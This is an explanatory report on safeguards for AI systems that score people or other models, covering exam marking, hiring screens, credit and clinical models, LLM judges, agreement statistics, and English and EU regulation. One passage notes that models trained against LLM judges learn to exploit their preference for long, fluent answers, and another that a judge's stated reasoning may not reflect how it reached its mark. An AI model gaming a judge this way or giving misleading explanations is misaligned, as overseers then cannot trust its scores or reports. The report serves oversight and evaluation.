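# Safeguards for AI systems that score, grade or recommend decisions about people and other AI systems

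## What AI evaluators are and where they are used

An AI evaluator is a model that produces a score, grade, ranking or recommended decision about a person, a piece of work or another AI system. Exam boards use evaluators to mark essays, and employers use them to sort job applications. Lenders, insurers and hospitals use them too. AI developers use them to grade other models' answers, because models produce answers far faster than people can read them. In all of these settings, people act on the outputs, some of which are wrong. Safeguards are the measures an institution takes to deal with these errors: limiting what the evaluator may decide, testing it before and during use, having people check some of its verdicts, hearing appeals and letting outsiders inspect the whole process.

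Deciding that an output is wrong requires a reference judgement to compare it with, which is the human mark, expert verdict or later outcome treated as the right answer. This is easy to establish for a one-word answer in chemistry, but two good examiners may give the same essay different marks and both have good reasons. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from England's exams regulator Ofqual, Williamson therefore treats "agreement" with the senior examiner as a better description than "accuracy" of what can be measured for essays.

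### Three kinds of evaluator

The simplest evaluators score features that their designers chose and can measure. Williamson's example is a question whose answer is "oxygen". A rule gives one mark to everyone who wrote the word and zero to everyone else, and an examiner decides which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol counts. Essay-scoring engines measure many properties of a text, sometimes more than a thousand, such as its length or the complexity of its vocabulary, and combine the measurements by a formula. Designers usually fit that formula to essays that people have already marked. But people still choose the features, and if the formula is simple, an expert can trace how each one affected the score.

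Some developers give a neural network a stock of human-marked answers and let it find whatever patterns in the text predict the mark, instead of choosing the features themselves. They either train the network from scratch or fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on the marked answers. Texas's scoring engine for its state tests learned from 3,000 answers that people had scored (The Texas Tribune, 2024). New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, retrains its essay marker on human-marked scripts after each round of exams. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) describes a separate model for each of the two exam questions, because the answers differ in length. Each model gives a score between 0 and 4, to two decimal places, for accuracy, content, language and structure.

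When a network learns which features to base marks on, nobody can simply read off which ones it uses. Its marks may depend on the quality of the argument, or on something that tends to accompany good argument. It can also learn the markers' prejudices along with their expertise. Close agreement with human marks doesn't show which features the network uses, because a model can predict an examiner's mark without using anything the examiner considers.

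An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose system trained on vast amounts of text, that is prompted to evaluate something. The prompt contains the material to judge, a rubric (written criteria for the score) and at most a few marked examples. The judge may score one text against the rubric, choose the better of two, check a text against a reference document, or attach a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*).

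An LLM judge can mark almost anything without anyone first collecting thousands of marked answers. This matters a lot in England, where examiners write new questions for each session and almost never try them out beforehand, so marked answers to train on rarely exist. But an LLM judge gives its user less control. It may give the same answer a different score on a second run, which a feature engine will not do, and the user cannot fully specify the data it was trained on. Williamson adds that putting a mark scheme in the prompt does not build the scheme into the model. Williamson also cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which essay-marking systems trained for a single question still tended to beat general-purpose ones. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so an exam board would want to repeat that comparison before relying on the result.

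### Models that predict a later outcome

All three kinds judge something that already exists, so if an essay mark is in doubt, an examiner can read the essay and supply a reference judgement. Credit models and many clinical models instead predict future events. A credit model estimates the chance that a borrower will default. A sepsis model estimates the chance that a hospital patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, within some number of hours. An expert cannot supply the same kind of reference judgement for a credit model, because a loan application does not show whether the borrower will default.

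For such models, the reference judgement arrives late or, for some people, never. A borrower may take years to default. A rejected applicant has no loan to default on, so the lender never learns whether the refusal was a mistake. Similarly, when a patient stays well after a model raises a sepsis alarm and doctors give antibiotics, the record looks the same whether the treatment prevented sepsis or the alarm was false.

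Hiring tools fall between the two. A program that scores how well a CV matches a job posting is judging a document, and a recruiter can check the score. But the employer presumably wants to know who would do the job well, and it will never find that out about the people it rejected.

### The range of use

Exam boards are among the more open users of AI evaluators. In May 2025, NZQA used its automated tool to mark a writing literacy assessment sat by over 55,000 New Zealand students, and returned results three and a half weeks earlier than the year before. Experienced human markers double-checked more than a third of the results, according to NZQA's *Embracing AI in student assessments* (2025). NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* explains that checking is heaviest for scores near the boundary between "Achieved" and "Not Achieved". England is more cautious, and Ofqual's rules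 do not allow AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark. In Singapore, the education ministry's tool Markly has a more limited role, helping teachers give feedback on essays, according to Tushara's *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (2026).

In recruitment, AI evaluators are often used to screen applications first. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the process in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The employer's system searches an application for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters it. An applicant who falls below a set threshold may be rejected before a recruiter sees the application. Employers do not always see this as an automated decision. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded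 that many of those automating recruitment were probably relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement, as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*.

Lenders use scores to decide whether to lend, how much, and at what rate. They used simple statistical models for this for decades before anyone called it AI. Insurers use models to sort claims into those they can pay at once, those that need a human adjuster, and those that look fraudulent. A health insurer may also use a model to recommend whether a policy should cover a treatment or a longer stay in care, where an error in the score can cause a patient to miss treatment.

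Hospitals use evaluators to rank patients by risk, and medical researchers increasingly use LLM judges to assess what other AI systems write. Li and colleagues found 134 studies of these medical LLM judges from January 2023 to February 2026, covering tasks such as clinical notes, diagnostic reasoning and summaries of radiology reports. Expert review is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures mostly count overlapping words, which is a poor guide to whether a discharge summary is medically correct. Developers outside medicine face the same pressures and now use LLM judges in much of their testing of AI systems, including safety tests, where the judge may decide whether a reply was harmful.

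### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when a wrong output can do serious harm, when the harm is hard to undo, or when one fault reaches many people. In practice, a use can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, so it helps to consider each one separately.

The harm an error causes depends on context as much as on the type of error. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who once received bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs sensitive for life. If an anaesthetist later gives such a patient high levels of oxygen, which is routine in surgery, severe lung damage may follow, and many of the reported cases ended in death. An AI system might summarise patients' records for the surgical team, with an LLM judge checking the summaries. Omitting an old prescription from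 a summary will usually do no harm, but omitting bleomycin could kill the patient. A judge that counts omissions without weighing their severity would give both summaries the same score.

Whether anyone can undo the harm depends partly on how the institution is set up. A New Zealand student who misses the literacy standard can try again at the next opportunity, and NZQA wanted faster results partly so that schools could help such students prepare. NZQA still calls the assessment high-stakes, which is reasonable because a wrong fail sets a student back by months and takes away some of their confidence. An applicant rejected by a filter is worse off in one respect, because the job goes to somebody else and a later correction does not bring it back.

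AI evaluators differ most from the people they replace in their reach. A tired examiner may mismark one pile of scripts, but a fault in a model recurs in every script that triggers it, in every school that uses the model. In hiring the scale can be very large, though the available figures need care. Job applicants are suing Workday, a maker of recruitment software, for discrimination. In filings of November 2026, the company said that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that the groups the applicants want to represent would include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, which are one party's arguments and not a court's findings. Workday also says that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed AI features, and that only 112 of the roughly 600 employers that appear in the applicants'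 declarations had done so. The total number of customers is therefore an upper limit on how many organisations a fault could affect, and the actual number may be much smaller.

Williamson cites an argument by Newton, a scholar of assessment, that parents and students forgive random error in marking more readily than systematic error. On this view, an exam is a social bargain that distributes opportunities without favour. Random error is unfair to the student it affects but doesn't break this bargain, whereas an evaluator that always marks down one way of writing does, even if it makes fewer errors overall.

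### An example exam

Suppose that 10,000 candidates sit a professional licensing exam and an AI evaluator passes or fails each one. Suppose also that a panel of experts with unlimited time would fail 2,000 of them, and that the panel's verdicts are correct. The evaluator fails 1,800 of those 2,000, but it also fails 1,200 of the 8,000 who should pass.

| | Should fail | Should pass | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
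| Evaluator fails | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Evaluator passes | 200 | 6,800 | 7,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The evaluator's sensitivity, the share of true fails that it marks as fails, is 1,800 / 2,000, or 90%. Its specificity, the share of true passes that it marks as passes, is 6,800 / 8,000, or 85%. It makes 200 + 1,200 = 1,400 errors in 10,000 cases, an error rate of 14%.

Of the 3,000 fails the evaluator issued, 1,800 were correct, so a candidate's fail letter has only a 60% chance of being right, even though the figures above sound respectable. Medical statisticians call this percentage the positive predictive value. A pass is much more dependable, since 6,800 of the 7,000 passes were correct, or about 97%.

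The gap between 90% and 60% comes from the make-up of the candidates. Most of them deserve to pass, so even a modest rate of wrongful fails among that large group yields many wrongful fails. If *p* is the share of candidates who should fail, then

reliability of a fail = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 20%, this is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.12), which again gives 60%. If the same evaluator, unchanged, grades a stronger group in which only 5% should fail, it correctly fails 450 people and wrongly fails 1,425, so a fail is right just 24% of the time.

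Total error also hides which kind of mistake an evaluator makes. A second evaluator that fails only 600 candidates, all unqualified, and passes the other 1,400 unqualified ones would also have a total error of 14%. It would fail no qualified candidates, but it would license seven times as many unqualified people as the first. Which evaluator is preferable depends on what the profession does and on whether failed candidates can appeal or resit, and no single error rate includes that information.

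### Two ways for a tested evaluator to fail

The table's figures describe the candidates on whom the evaluator was tested, and they may not hold for the next sitting. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to validate the evaluator and those it now scores. (Validation means gathering evidence that scores mean what their users say they mean, for a stated use.) New questions can cause it, and so can a training college that teaches an unfamiliar but correct method. The other cause is incentive pressure, the effect that people or systems have on scores when they stand to gain from a particular result. Williamson mentions that the designers of an essay engine must decide whether to count length, which can bring the engine's marks closer to human ones although length is no merit in itself. A coaching firm that notices this can tell weak candidates to pad their essays.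 If 400 of the 1,800 candidates whom the evaluator rightly failed learn to pass in this way, sensitivity drops from 90% to 70%. LLM judges can be exploited in the same way. Li and colleagues note that they may favour longer responses or overrate fluent but weak reasoning, so a developer who trains a model to score well with such a judge will tend to get long, fluent answers. New cases expose an evaluator's flaws more or less by accident, whereas people with something to gain search for them, so a flaw that affected one script in a thousand during validation can be common a year later.

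## Deciding what the evaluator may decide, and how much evidence that needs

The damage such a flaw does depends on what the institution lets the evaluator decide. If an essay marker overrates length and its mark is final, padded essays pass. If it only picks out essays for a second reading, the same flaw mostly sends examiners to the wrong essays. So before it tests anything, an institution has to write down what the score should measure, which decision it will be used for, whom it covers, and how it should relate to human judgement.

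The board that runs the example exam might write that a fail means the candidate lacks knowledge that a new practitioner needs, that a candidate who fails cannot get a licence until the next sitting, and that the candidates include people who trained abroad and write in a second language. Each of these statements needs its own evidence.

### The validity argument

Assessment researchers use the term "validity argument" for the reasoning that connects such statements to evidence. Williamson's version has five links. For the licensing exam, the questions must draw out the relevant knowledge, and the marks must reflect the quality of the answers. This year's questions must fairly represent the others the board could have asked. Doing well in the exam must indicate competence outside it, and the results must be a good enough guide for granting licences. An evaluator takes over the marking, but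 it can also weaken the other links. Candidates who know that a machine will read their answers may write for the machine, and a trial on old scripts, written for human readers, would not reveal this.

The argument always concerns a particular use, so a vendor cannot supply it ready-made with the software. An engine that marks school essays well may do badly on short answers about drug doses, or on the same task with different candidates. Williamson cites a 2024 validity study by Casabianca and colleagues, who noted that prompting an off-the-shelf model takes little effort but gathering the evidence to support its marks is slow and costly. An English-language test that sets the same kinds of task to similar candidates every month can spread that cost over many sittings, but much of it recurs each summer for an exam with new questions.

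### Four aims, and why agreement is not enough

Williamson lists four relationships that an evaluator can have to human marking, taken from a 2013 work by another author named Williamson. The evaluator can predict the mark a person would have given, by any method that works. It can complement human markers by assessing some qualities better than they do and leaving others to them. It can replicate their marking, including its faults, or it can improve on it.

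A board that wants an evaluator to predict human marks has to show that it agrees closely with them on new scripts, and that human marks deserve to be the target. If the evaluator is meant to complement human markers, the board has to show which qualities each side judges well, and that combining their marks doesn't credit the same merit twice. If it is meant to replicate human marking, the board needs evidence about both its marks and how it reaches them. Few boards would want replication, because it preserves the inconsistency of human marking. Agreement with human marks can't show that an evaluator improves on them, because a better marker would disagree with people wherever they were wrong. To show improvement, the board needs an independent standard, such as a panel of experts with plenty of time, or candidates' later performance at work.

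The example exam shows that a high rate of agreement with an examiner can leave an evaluator's accuracy uncertain. Suppose that an ordinary examiner, reading at ordinary speed, would give the wrong verdict on 1,000 of the 10,000 candidates, and that an evaluator gives the same verdict as the examiner on 90% of them. If the 1,000 disagreements are all on candidates the examiner misjudged, the evaluator is right every time. If they are all on candidates the examiner judged correctly, the evaluator repeats the examiner's 1,000 mistakes and adds 1,000 of its own. The evaluator in the example, which makes 1,400 errors, would share 700 of them with the examiner.

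Agreement figures can also hide systematic error, for instance if the evaluator penalises spelling mistakes more heavily than examiners do and so marks down one group. Williamson adds that a neural network might base its score on the first half of an answer and ignore the rest. Ofqual's rules require markers to consider all the admissible evidence, and an exam board could not show compliance just by giving the network the whole script.

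What else the board can find out depends on the type of system. Williamson's comparison, slightly condensed, runs as follows.

| Property | Engine with chosen features | Network trained on marked answers | Language model fine-tuned on marked answers | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can trace how it produced a mark | Yes | No | No | No |
| Relies on features relevant to the exam | Designers control this | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
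| Same answer always gets the same mark | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Reliability of its marks | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing |
| Developer can fully specify the training data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Developer controls the training data | Yes | Yes | Only the marked answers | No |
| May learn bias from human marking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
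| May learn bias from other data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The board has to experiment to find out whether length affects the marks in any of the last three, for example by padding answers with empty sentences and checking whether the marks change. An LLM judge that has seen no marked scripts won't have learned the biases of the board's own examiners, but it may have picked up others from its general training.

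An LLM judge's explanation of its mark is weak evidence that the mark is sound, even when the explanation is plausible. The framework by Casabianca and colleagues lists expert review of a model's written reasoning among the evidence to collect, but Williamson cites research showing that such reasoning need not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. An explanation that misdescribes the response being marked is still a good reason to check the mark again.

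Ferrara and Qunbar, whom Williamson quotes, proposed in 2022 to accept an engine that people don't fully understand if significant portions of its features are explainable and relevant, and if it marks at least as accurately as people. A board could meet this standard, but nobody has agreed what counts as a significant portion.

### Five roles for an evaluator

When the evaluator is the *sole decider*, its verdict stands unless the candidate appeals. This is the fastest and cheapest arrangement, and results don't depend on whether a candidate gets a strict or tired examiner. Those advantages may be enough to justify it for a practice test. In the example exam, however, the results would be released with all 1,400 errors.

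An evaluator used as a first marker marks every script, and people re-mark some of them. If examiners re-mark all 3,000 fails and make no mistakes, the 1,200 candidates who should have passed will pass, for less than a third of the work of marking every script by hand. The 200 unqualified people who passed keep their licences, because nobody re-marks their scripts. Random checks cover passes as well, but Williamson points out that when a check finds a bad mark nobody can explain, the board can't tell which other scripts the same fault affected. It then has to ask whether people need to re-mark every script.

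When the evaluator is used as a second marker, it and an examiner mark every script separately, and a senior examiner settles the disagreements. This saves no human work compared with single human marking, but it takes far less than having two people read everything. If the two markers agree on 90% of 10,000 scripts, the senior examiner reads the other 1,000 and, if always right, corrects the 300 examiner errors that the evaluator did not share. The 700 errors that both markers made remain, because the senior examiner only sees scripts on which they disagree.

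Suppose instead that the evaluator made the same number of errors, but independently of the examiner. The two would agree on about 79% of scripts and share only about 140 errors. The senior examiner would have 2,120 scripts to read, but only those 140 wrong verdicts would remain. A board choosing a second marker should therefore find out where the system and its examiner both make errors, rather than simply pick the system that agrees with the examiner most often.

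An evaluator can act as a sorter of cases, deciding those it handles well and passing the rest to people. This puts expert time where it is most useful, provided the evaluator can tell which cases are hard. Williamson warns that a language model's reported confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right. Sorting can also be unfair. People and the evaluator apply slightly different standards, so two similar candidates may be held to different ones if the evaluator decides one case and passes on the other.

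An evaluator can check the quality of human marking. Examiners set all the marks, and the evaluator looks for examiners whose marking has drifted from the standard, so that the board can retrain them. This saves no marking time, but a mistake by the evaluator usually leads only to an unnecessary conversation with an examiner, and no candidate's mark changes until a person has looked into it. An institution new to AI evaluators can start with this use and collect, at low risk, much of the evidence it would need before giving an evaluator more authority.

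The frameworks that Williamson reviews all require more evidence as the stakes of the exam and the evaluator's weight in the final result increase, much as banks sort their models into risk tiers. They differ on how closely the evaluator must agree with human marks. The guidelines from ETS, an American testing organisation, set no single threshold, and each board is expected to justify its own. A framework from 2012 suggests thresholds for evaluators that check human marks or count alongside them, and notes that a sole marker may need stricter ones. A sole marker also needs a closer match between the features it uses and the quality it should measure, which the table lists as unknown for most systems.

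### England's rule and the argument over it

Ofqual wrote to all exam boards and other awarding organisations in September 2023 to say that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. In its policy paper on AI, Ofqual (2024) explained that the rules require a human judgement in marking decisions, and that it was also being cautious because bias, inaccuracy and opaque marking could treat students unfairly. Better evidence could address the concerns about unfairness but not the requirement for a human, because only a person can be an assessor under Ofqual's definition, as the awarding body Gateway Qualifications explains in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*. Ofqual would have to change its rules to allow even a flawless AI evaluator to be the sole marker.

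The rule does not cover computer marking in which human experts set the marking rules and the system cannot go beyond them, because Ofqual does not count this as AI. A program that looks for the word "oxygen" is therefore acceptable. It is less clear whether AI may mark first if people check its work. Williamson's working paper, which Ofqual published in January 2026, mostly describes the ban as covering a "sole" marker, but in one place it says "sole or primary". Under the broader wording, England would probably not allow New Zealand's arrangement, in which people double-check about a third of the results. The paper leaves open how much human involvement is enough.

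Williamson concludes that there are principled arguments for AI marking under the right conditions, but that the evidence so far does not support a general case for using it in high-stakes qualifications. Many of the studies behind that conclusion tested GPT-4 or similar models, which are much weaker than today's systems. Even with stronger models, evidence from the particular exam is still needed, because they can also give marks for the wrong thing in some groups of scripts.

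Ofqual revised its policy paper on 16 July 2026. The new summary gives much more space to efficiency, productivity and growth than the old one did, and names the business secretary among the ministers who asked for it, but the policy itself did not change. BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, reposted the regulator's notice as *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, which includes the line "our regulatory approach remains the same". RM, which sells assessment software and is adding AI marking to it, observes in *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

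In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association replied that human marking is not perfectly consistent either. Examiners tire and their standards drift, which is why boards already use double marking and statistical monitoring. The association, whose members include technology providers, thinks the useful question is whether AI can make the whole process fairer and more accurate. It describes a project that reached more than 91% agreement with moderated benchmark marks across tens of thousands of responses, and that sent low-confidence cases to people. It doesn't name the project. It also doesn't say how many cases went to people or whether the 91% includes them, so a reader cannot tell how accurate the evaluator was on the cases it decided alone.

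The association is right that perfection is the wrong standard, but its point about double marking also supports a stricter comparison. Williamson reports a similar dispute among philosophers over whether people demand more transparency from AI than from one another. Zerilli and colleagues think they do, since human reasoning is opaque too. Maclure replies that comparing a machine with one person's mind is misleading, because institutions have procedures to catch individuals' errors. Maclure's view seems better for exams, and it implies that a board should compare the marking process it would have with the evaluator against the process it has now, including training, monitoring and appeals.

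### What the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers many sectors, while Ofqual regulates one. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including deciding admission to education, evaluating learning outcomes, screening job applications, monitoring workers' performance, judging creditworthiness, deciding eligibility for public benefits, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The list does not include LLM judges that grade only other models' answers.

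A system in a listed field can escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment, or because it detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and tracking how well each examiner marks may itself count as monitoring workers' performance, so an evaluator that checks examiners' marking may not qualify. The law firm Paul Weiss reported in July 2026 that the European Commission had issued draft guidelines on classification, which institutions with borderline cases will need to follow.

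Under the Act, most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the system, make it keep logs, test its accuracy and robustness, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Some deployers, including public bodies and lenders, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. An exam board that builds its own evaluator takes on both sets of duties.

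These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply regardless, by August 2030 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A public exam board that buys an evaluator early could therefore use it for years before the Act's main safeguards apply.

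### Recording the choices

Whatever the law requires, a later reviewer can judge these decisions only if someone wrote them down. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a form for recording them for LLM judges, with 45 questions on five cards. The context card covers the task, its known risks, the cases and the people who will use the results. The criteria card covers what the judge should evaluate, how the developers chose and validated the criteria, what those criteria miss, and whether anyone should evaluate this quality at all. The prototyping card records which models and prompts the developers tried, whether the test set included hard cases, and when they stopped making changes. The pipeline card records the model version, the date of access, the full prompt and how output is turned into a score. The evaluation card covers the developers' evidence and its limits,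 the harm that wrong results could do, and plans for maintaining or retiring the judge.

Some of the most routine entries may be the most useful. Companies can update a model without notice, so a board that recorded only a product name could not tell whether this year's judge is the one it tested. If a team tries fifty prompts and reports only the best result, its figures will probably make the judge look better than it is. A full list of attempts would reveal this.

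Chehbouni and colleagues developed the cards around text summaries, safety training for AI models and data labelling, and they caution that the framework may not work in every setting. They do not test whether filling in the cards leads to better judges. The cards also have gaps for decisions about people, since none of the 45 questions covers who is responsible for the final decision or how someone can challenge it. A licensing board would have to add both and state plainly which verdicts the evaluator may issue alone.

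## Checking the evaluator against human judges

A licensing board has to know how often an evaluator's verdicts would match those of competent people before it decides which verdicts the evaluator may issue alone. It draws a random sample of scripts from the kind of candidates the evaluator will mark, and has two examiners mark each script without seeing the evaluator's score or each other's. It then measures how well the examiners agree with each other and how well the evaluator agrees with them, overall and for separate groups of candidates.

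Examiners who can see a machine's mark tend to move their own marks closer to it, so without blind marking the board would partly be measuring their deference. The second examiner matters just as much, because the evaluator's agreement with an examiner has to be compared with how often two examiners agree. If an evaluator gives the same grade as an examiner on 70% of scripts, that is poor where two examiners agree on 95%, but about as good as can be expected where they agree on 70%.

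Texas checks its scoring engine against human markers on a large scale. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers nearly 9.7 million answers to reading and writing questions, all marked by the engine. People who did not see the engine's scores also marked a random sample of roughly a tenth of the answers. A second person read a quarter of the short answers and all of the essays in that sample.

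Even a carefully designed check can leave out difficult cases. When the state's contractor retrained the engine partway through, it received mostly answers on which two readers had agreed. This made human agreement look better than it was, so the contractor had to go back to the full random sample for its figures on short answers. The published agreement figures also leave out answers that fixed rules had already scored zero. About 15% of third-grade essays received these zeros because they had fewer than nine words or consisted mostly of text copied from the question or passage. The zeros may well be right, but the agreement figures don't show whether they are.

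### Four measures of agreement

Exact agreement is the share of scripts on which two markers give the same grade. Adjacent agreement also counts grades one step apart. The standardised mean difference is the evaluator's average mark minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the marks, which measures how widely they spread. The difference shows whether the evaluator marks more generously or more harshly than the humans overall.

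Quadratic weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two markers with the disagreement that chance would produce. Number the grades 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let Oᵢⱼ be the number of scripts that the human puts in grade *i* and the evaluator in grade *j*. Let Eᵢⱼ be the number expected there if the evaluator gave out the same collection of grades at random, which is the human's total for grade *i* times the evaluator's total for grade *j*, divided by the number of scripts. Then

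κ = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ] / [Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ].

Squaring the differences makes a two-grade error count four times as much as a one-grade error. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose examiners grade 100 essays, rating 20 low, 60 middle and 20 high. One evaluator calls every essay "middle". Another agrees with the examiners on all the middle essays, half of the low ones and half of the high ones, and calls the rest "middle".

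| | Marks everything "middle" | Finds half of each extreme |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 80% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Standardised mean difference | 0 | 0 |
| Squared differences, observed | 40 | 20 |
| Squared differences, expected by chance | 40 | 60 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0 | 0.67 |

The first evaluator's marks contain no information about which essays are better, but only kappa shows this. Its adjacent agreement is perfect, and its average matches the examiners' exactly. For the second evaluator, the 60 points of disagreement expected by chance are made up of 24 on the low essays, 12 on the middle ones and 24 on the high ones.

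In the example exam, which has only two grades, kappa distinguishes between two evaluators with the same rate of exact agreement. The exam's evaluator and the alternative that fails only 600 candidates both agree with the expert panel on 86% of verdicts, but their kappas are 0.63 and 0.41, respectively.

Kappa depends on who sat the exam. If candidates are very alike, chance alone produces little disagreement, so errors of the same size lower kappa more. A board therefore can't conclude that one evaluator is better than another by comparing kappas from different sets of candidates.

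### The usual thresholds and what they miss

Most testing programmes use thresholds from a framework that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. (This is the Williamson who drew up the four aims for automated marking described earlier, not the author of Ofqual's working paper.) Either kappa or the correlation between human and machine marks should be at least 0.70. Kappa should also be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans, and the standardised mean difference should be within 0.15 either way. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain the 0.70 threshold in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. At that correlation, the machine accounts for roughly half of the variation in human marks, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) describes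 values above 0.80 as strong agreement.

The evaluator in the example exam would miss two of these targets. Its kappa is 0.63, and its standardised mean difference is about 0.23 towards harshness, because it fails 30% of candidates while the panel fails 20%.

Texas applies the same limits to live marking and adds another: exact agreement may be at most 5.25 percentage points below the human figure. In the full random sample, every question met the state's criteria. On the 16 short-answer questions, two readers gave the same score to 84.8% of answers on average, while the engine matched the final human score on 87.1%. The comparison with people is useful because human readers can fail the 0.70 kappa test too. On one fourth-grade question, they reached only 0.68, while the engine reached 0.74.

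This comparison favors the engine more than it appears to. When two readers disagreed on the score for a short answer, an expert decided it. The Texas Education Agency compared the engine's scores with the scores that stood after the expert's decisions, but it compared the readers with each other using their original scores.

Beating human agreement is also easier than it sounds. Suppose two examiners' marks correlate at 0.64. Each mark reflects both what examiners in general would think of the script and one examiner's leanings that day. In statistics, the script's true score is the average mark that an unlimited number of examiners would give it. If the two examiners are equally reliable, each one's marks correlate with the true score at √0.64, or 0.80, so a perfect predictor of the true score would correlate with a single examiner's marks at 0.80. An evaluator that correlates with a single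 examiner's marks at 0.70 beats the second examiner, but its correlation with the true score is only 0.70 / 0.80, or about 0.88, which leaves nearly a quarter of the variation in true scores unexplained.

Researchers at ETS have therefore proposed measuring against the true score directly. If *M* is the machine's mark and *T* the true score, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error is

PRMSE = 1 − average of (M − T)² / variance of T.

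PRMSE equals 1 when the machine predicts true scores perfectly and 0 when it does no better than giving everyone the average mark. Unlike kappa, it isn't lowered by noisy human marking. To estimate it, the board needs some scripts with two human marks, but not many. In the English-language test that Casabianca and colleagues analysed, 568 of 11,532 test takers had them. They also found a question on which an engine had a kappa of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01, both comfortably acceptable, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. There is no agreed minimum for PRMSE, so it is better for prompting an investigation than for passing or failing an evaluator.

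None of the 2012 thresholds measures where on the scale the errors fall. An evaluator can reach a kappa of 0.75 and still make most of its mistakes at the pass mark, so a board should also tabulate pass and fail verdicts directly, as in the example exam. As a safeguard, Texas has automatically rescored essays since December 2025 when a student is one point away from the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. A state law will require hand rescoring on certain tests from the 2027–28 school year.

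Testing bodies now put less weight on fixed numbers. Williamson reports that the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers, in their 2025 guidelines, tell boards to examine the distribution of scores and the size and nature of discrepancies, including outliers. ETS adds in its guidance that a gap between a machine and a person means something different from a gap between two people. Two examiners differ mostly through individual quirks, which tend to even out over many scripts, but a machine can differ from all examiners in the same direction on the same kind of script, and having that machine mark more scripts won't even this out. For LLM judges, a board should also run the same scripts several times and report how much the marks vary.

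### Marks pulled to the middle

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, which a Cambridge-led team published in May 2026, tested LLM judges on work that is hard to mark. At three British universities, 125 psychology students volunteered 761 essays they had written for 87 assignments between 2022 and 2025. The team had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mark the essays. It tried 27 prompts on each model, varying how much of the rubric it supplied, what it told the model about the usual spread of marks, and how the model had to reason. It used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then ran that prompt on all of them. Finally, it combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

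| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Essays | 133 | 172 | 456 |
| Same degree band as the official mark | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Average difference, in marks out of 100 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The degree bands are first, upper second, lower second, third and fail. Rank correlation measures how similarly two markers order the essays, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. All three kappas are below 0.70, but the Cambridge figure was close to what OpRaise expected between two human markers of such essays. OpRaise based that expectation on the sector in general, because the study compared the models with each essay's official mark and did not have new examiners mark the essays blind.

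The evaluator's agreement with human markers varies between universities more than one would like. In *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the University of Cambridge says the researchers suspect this is due to the range of grades, which was narrowest at Cambridge, where students wrote under exam conditions, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where all the essays were coursework. This would explain the agreement on bands, since an evaluator that gives middling marks does well when most essays are middling. It explains the kappas less well, because a narrow range usually lowers kappa and rank correlation, yet Cambridge has the highest of both. There is probably another cause too, perhaps the difference between exam answers and coursework. Whatever the cause, a university that relied on the Cambridge figure could be badly wrong about how well the evaluator would mark its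 own essays.

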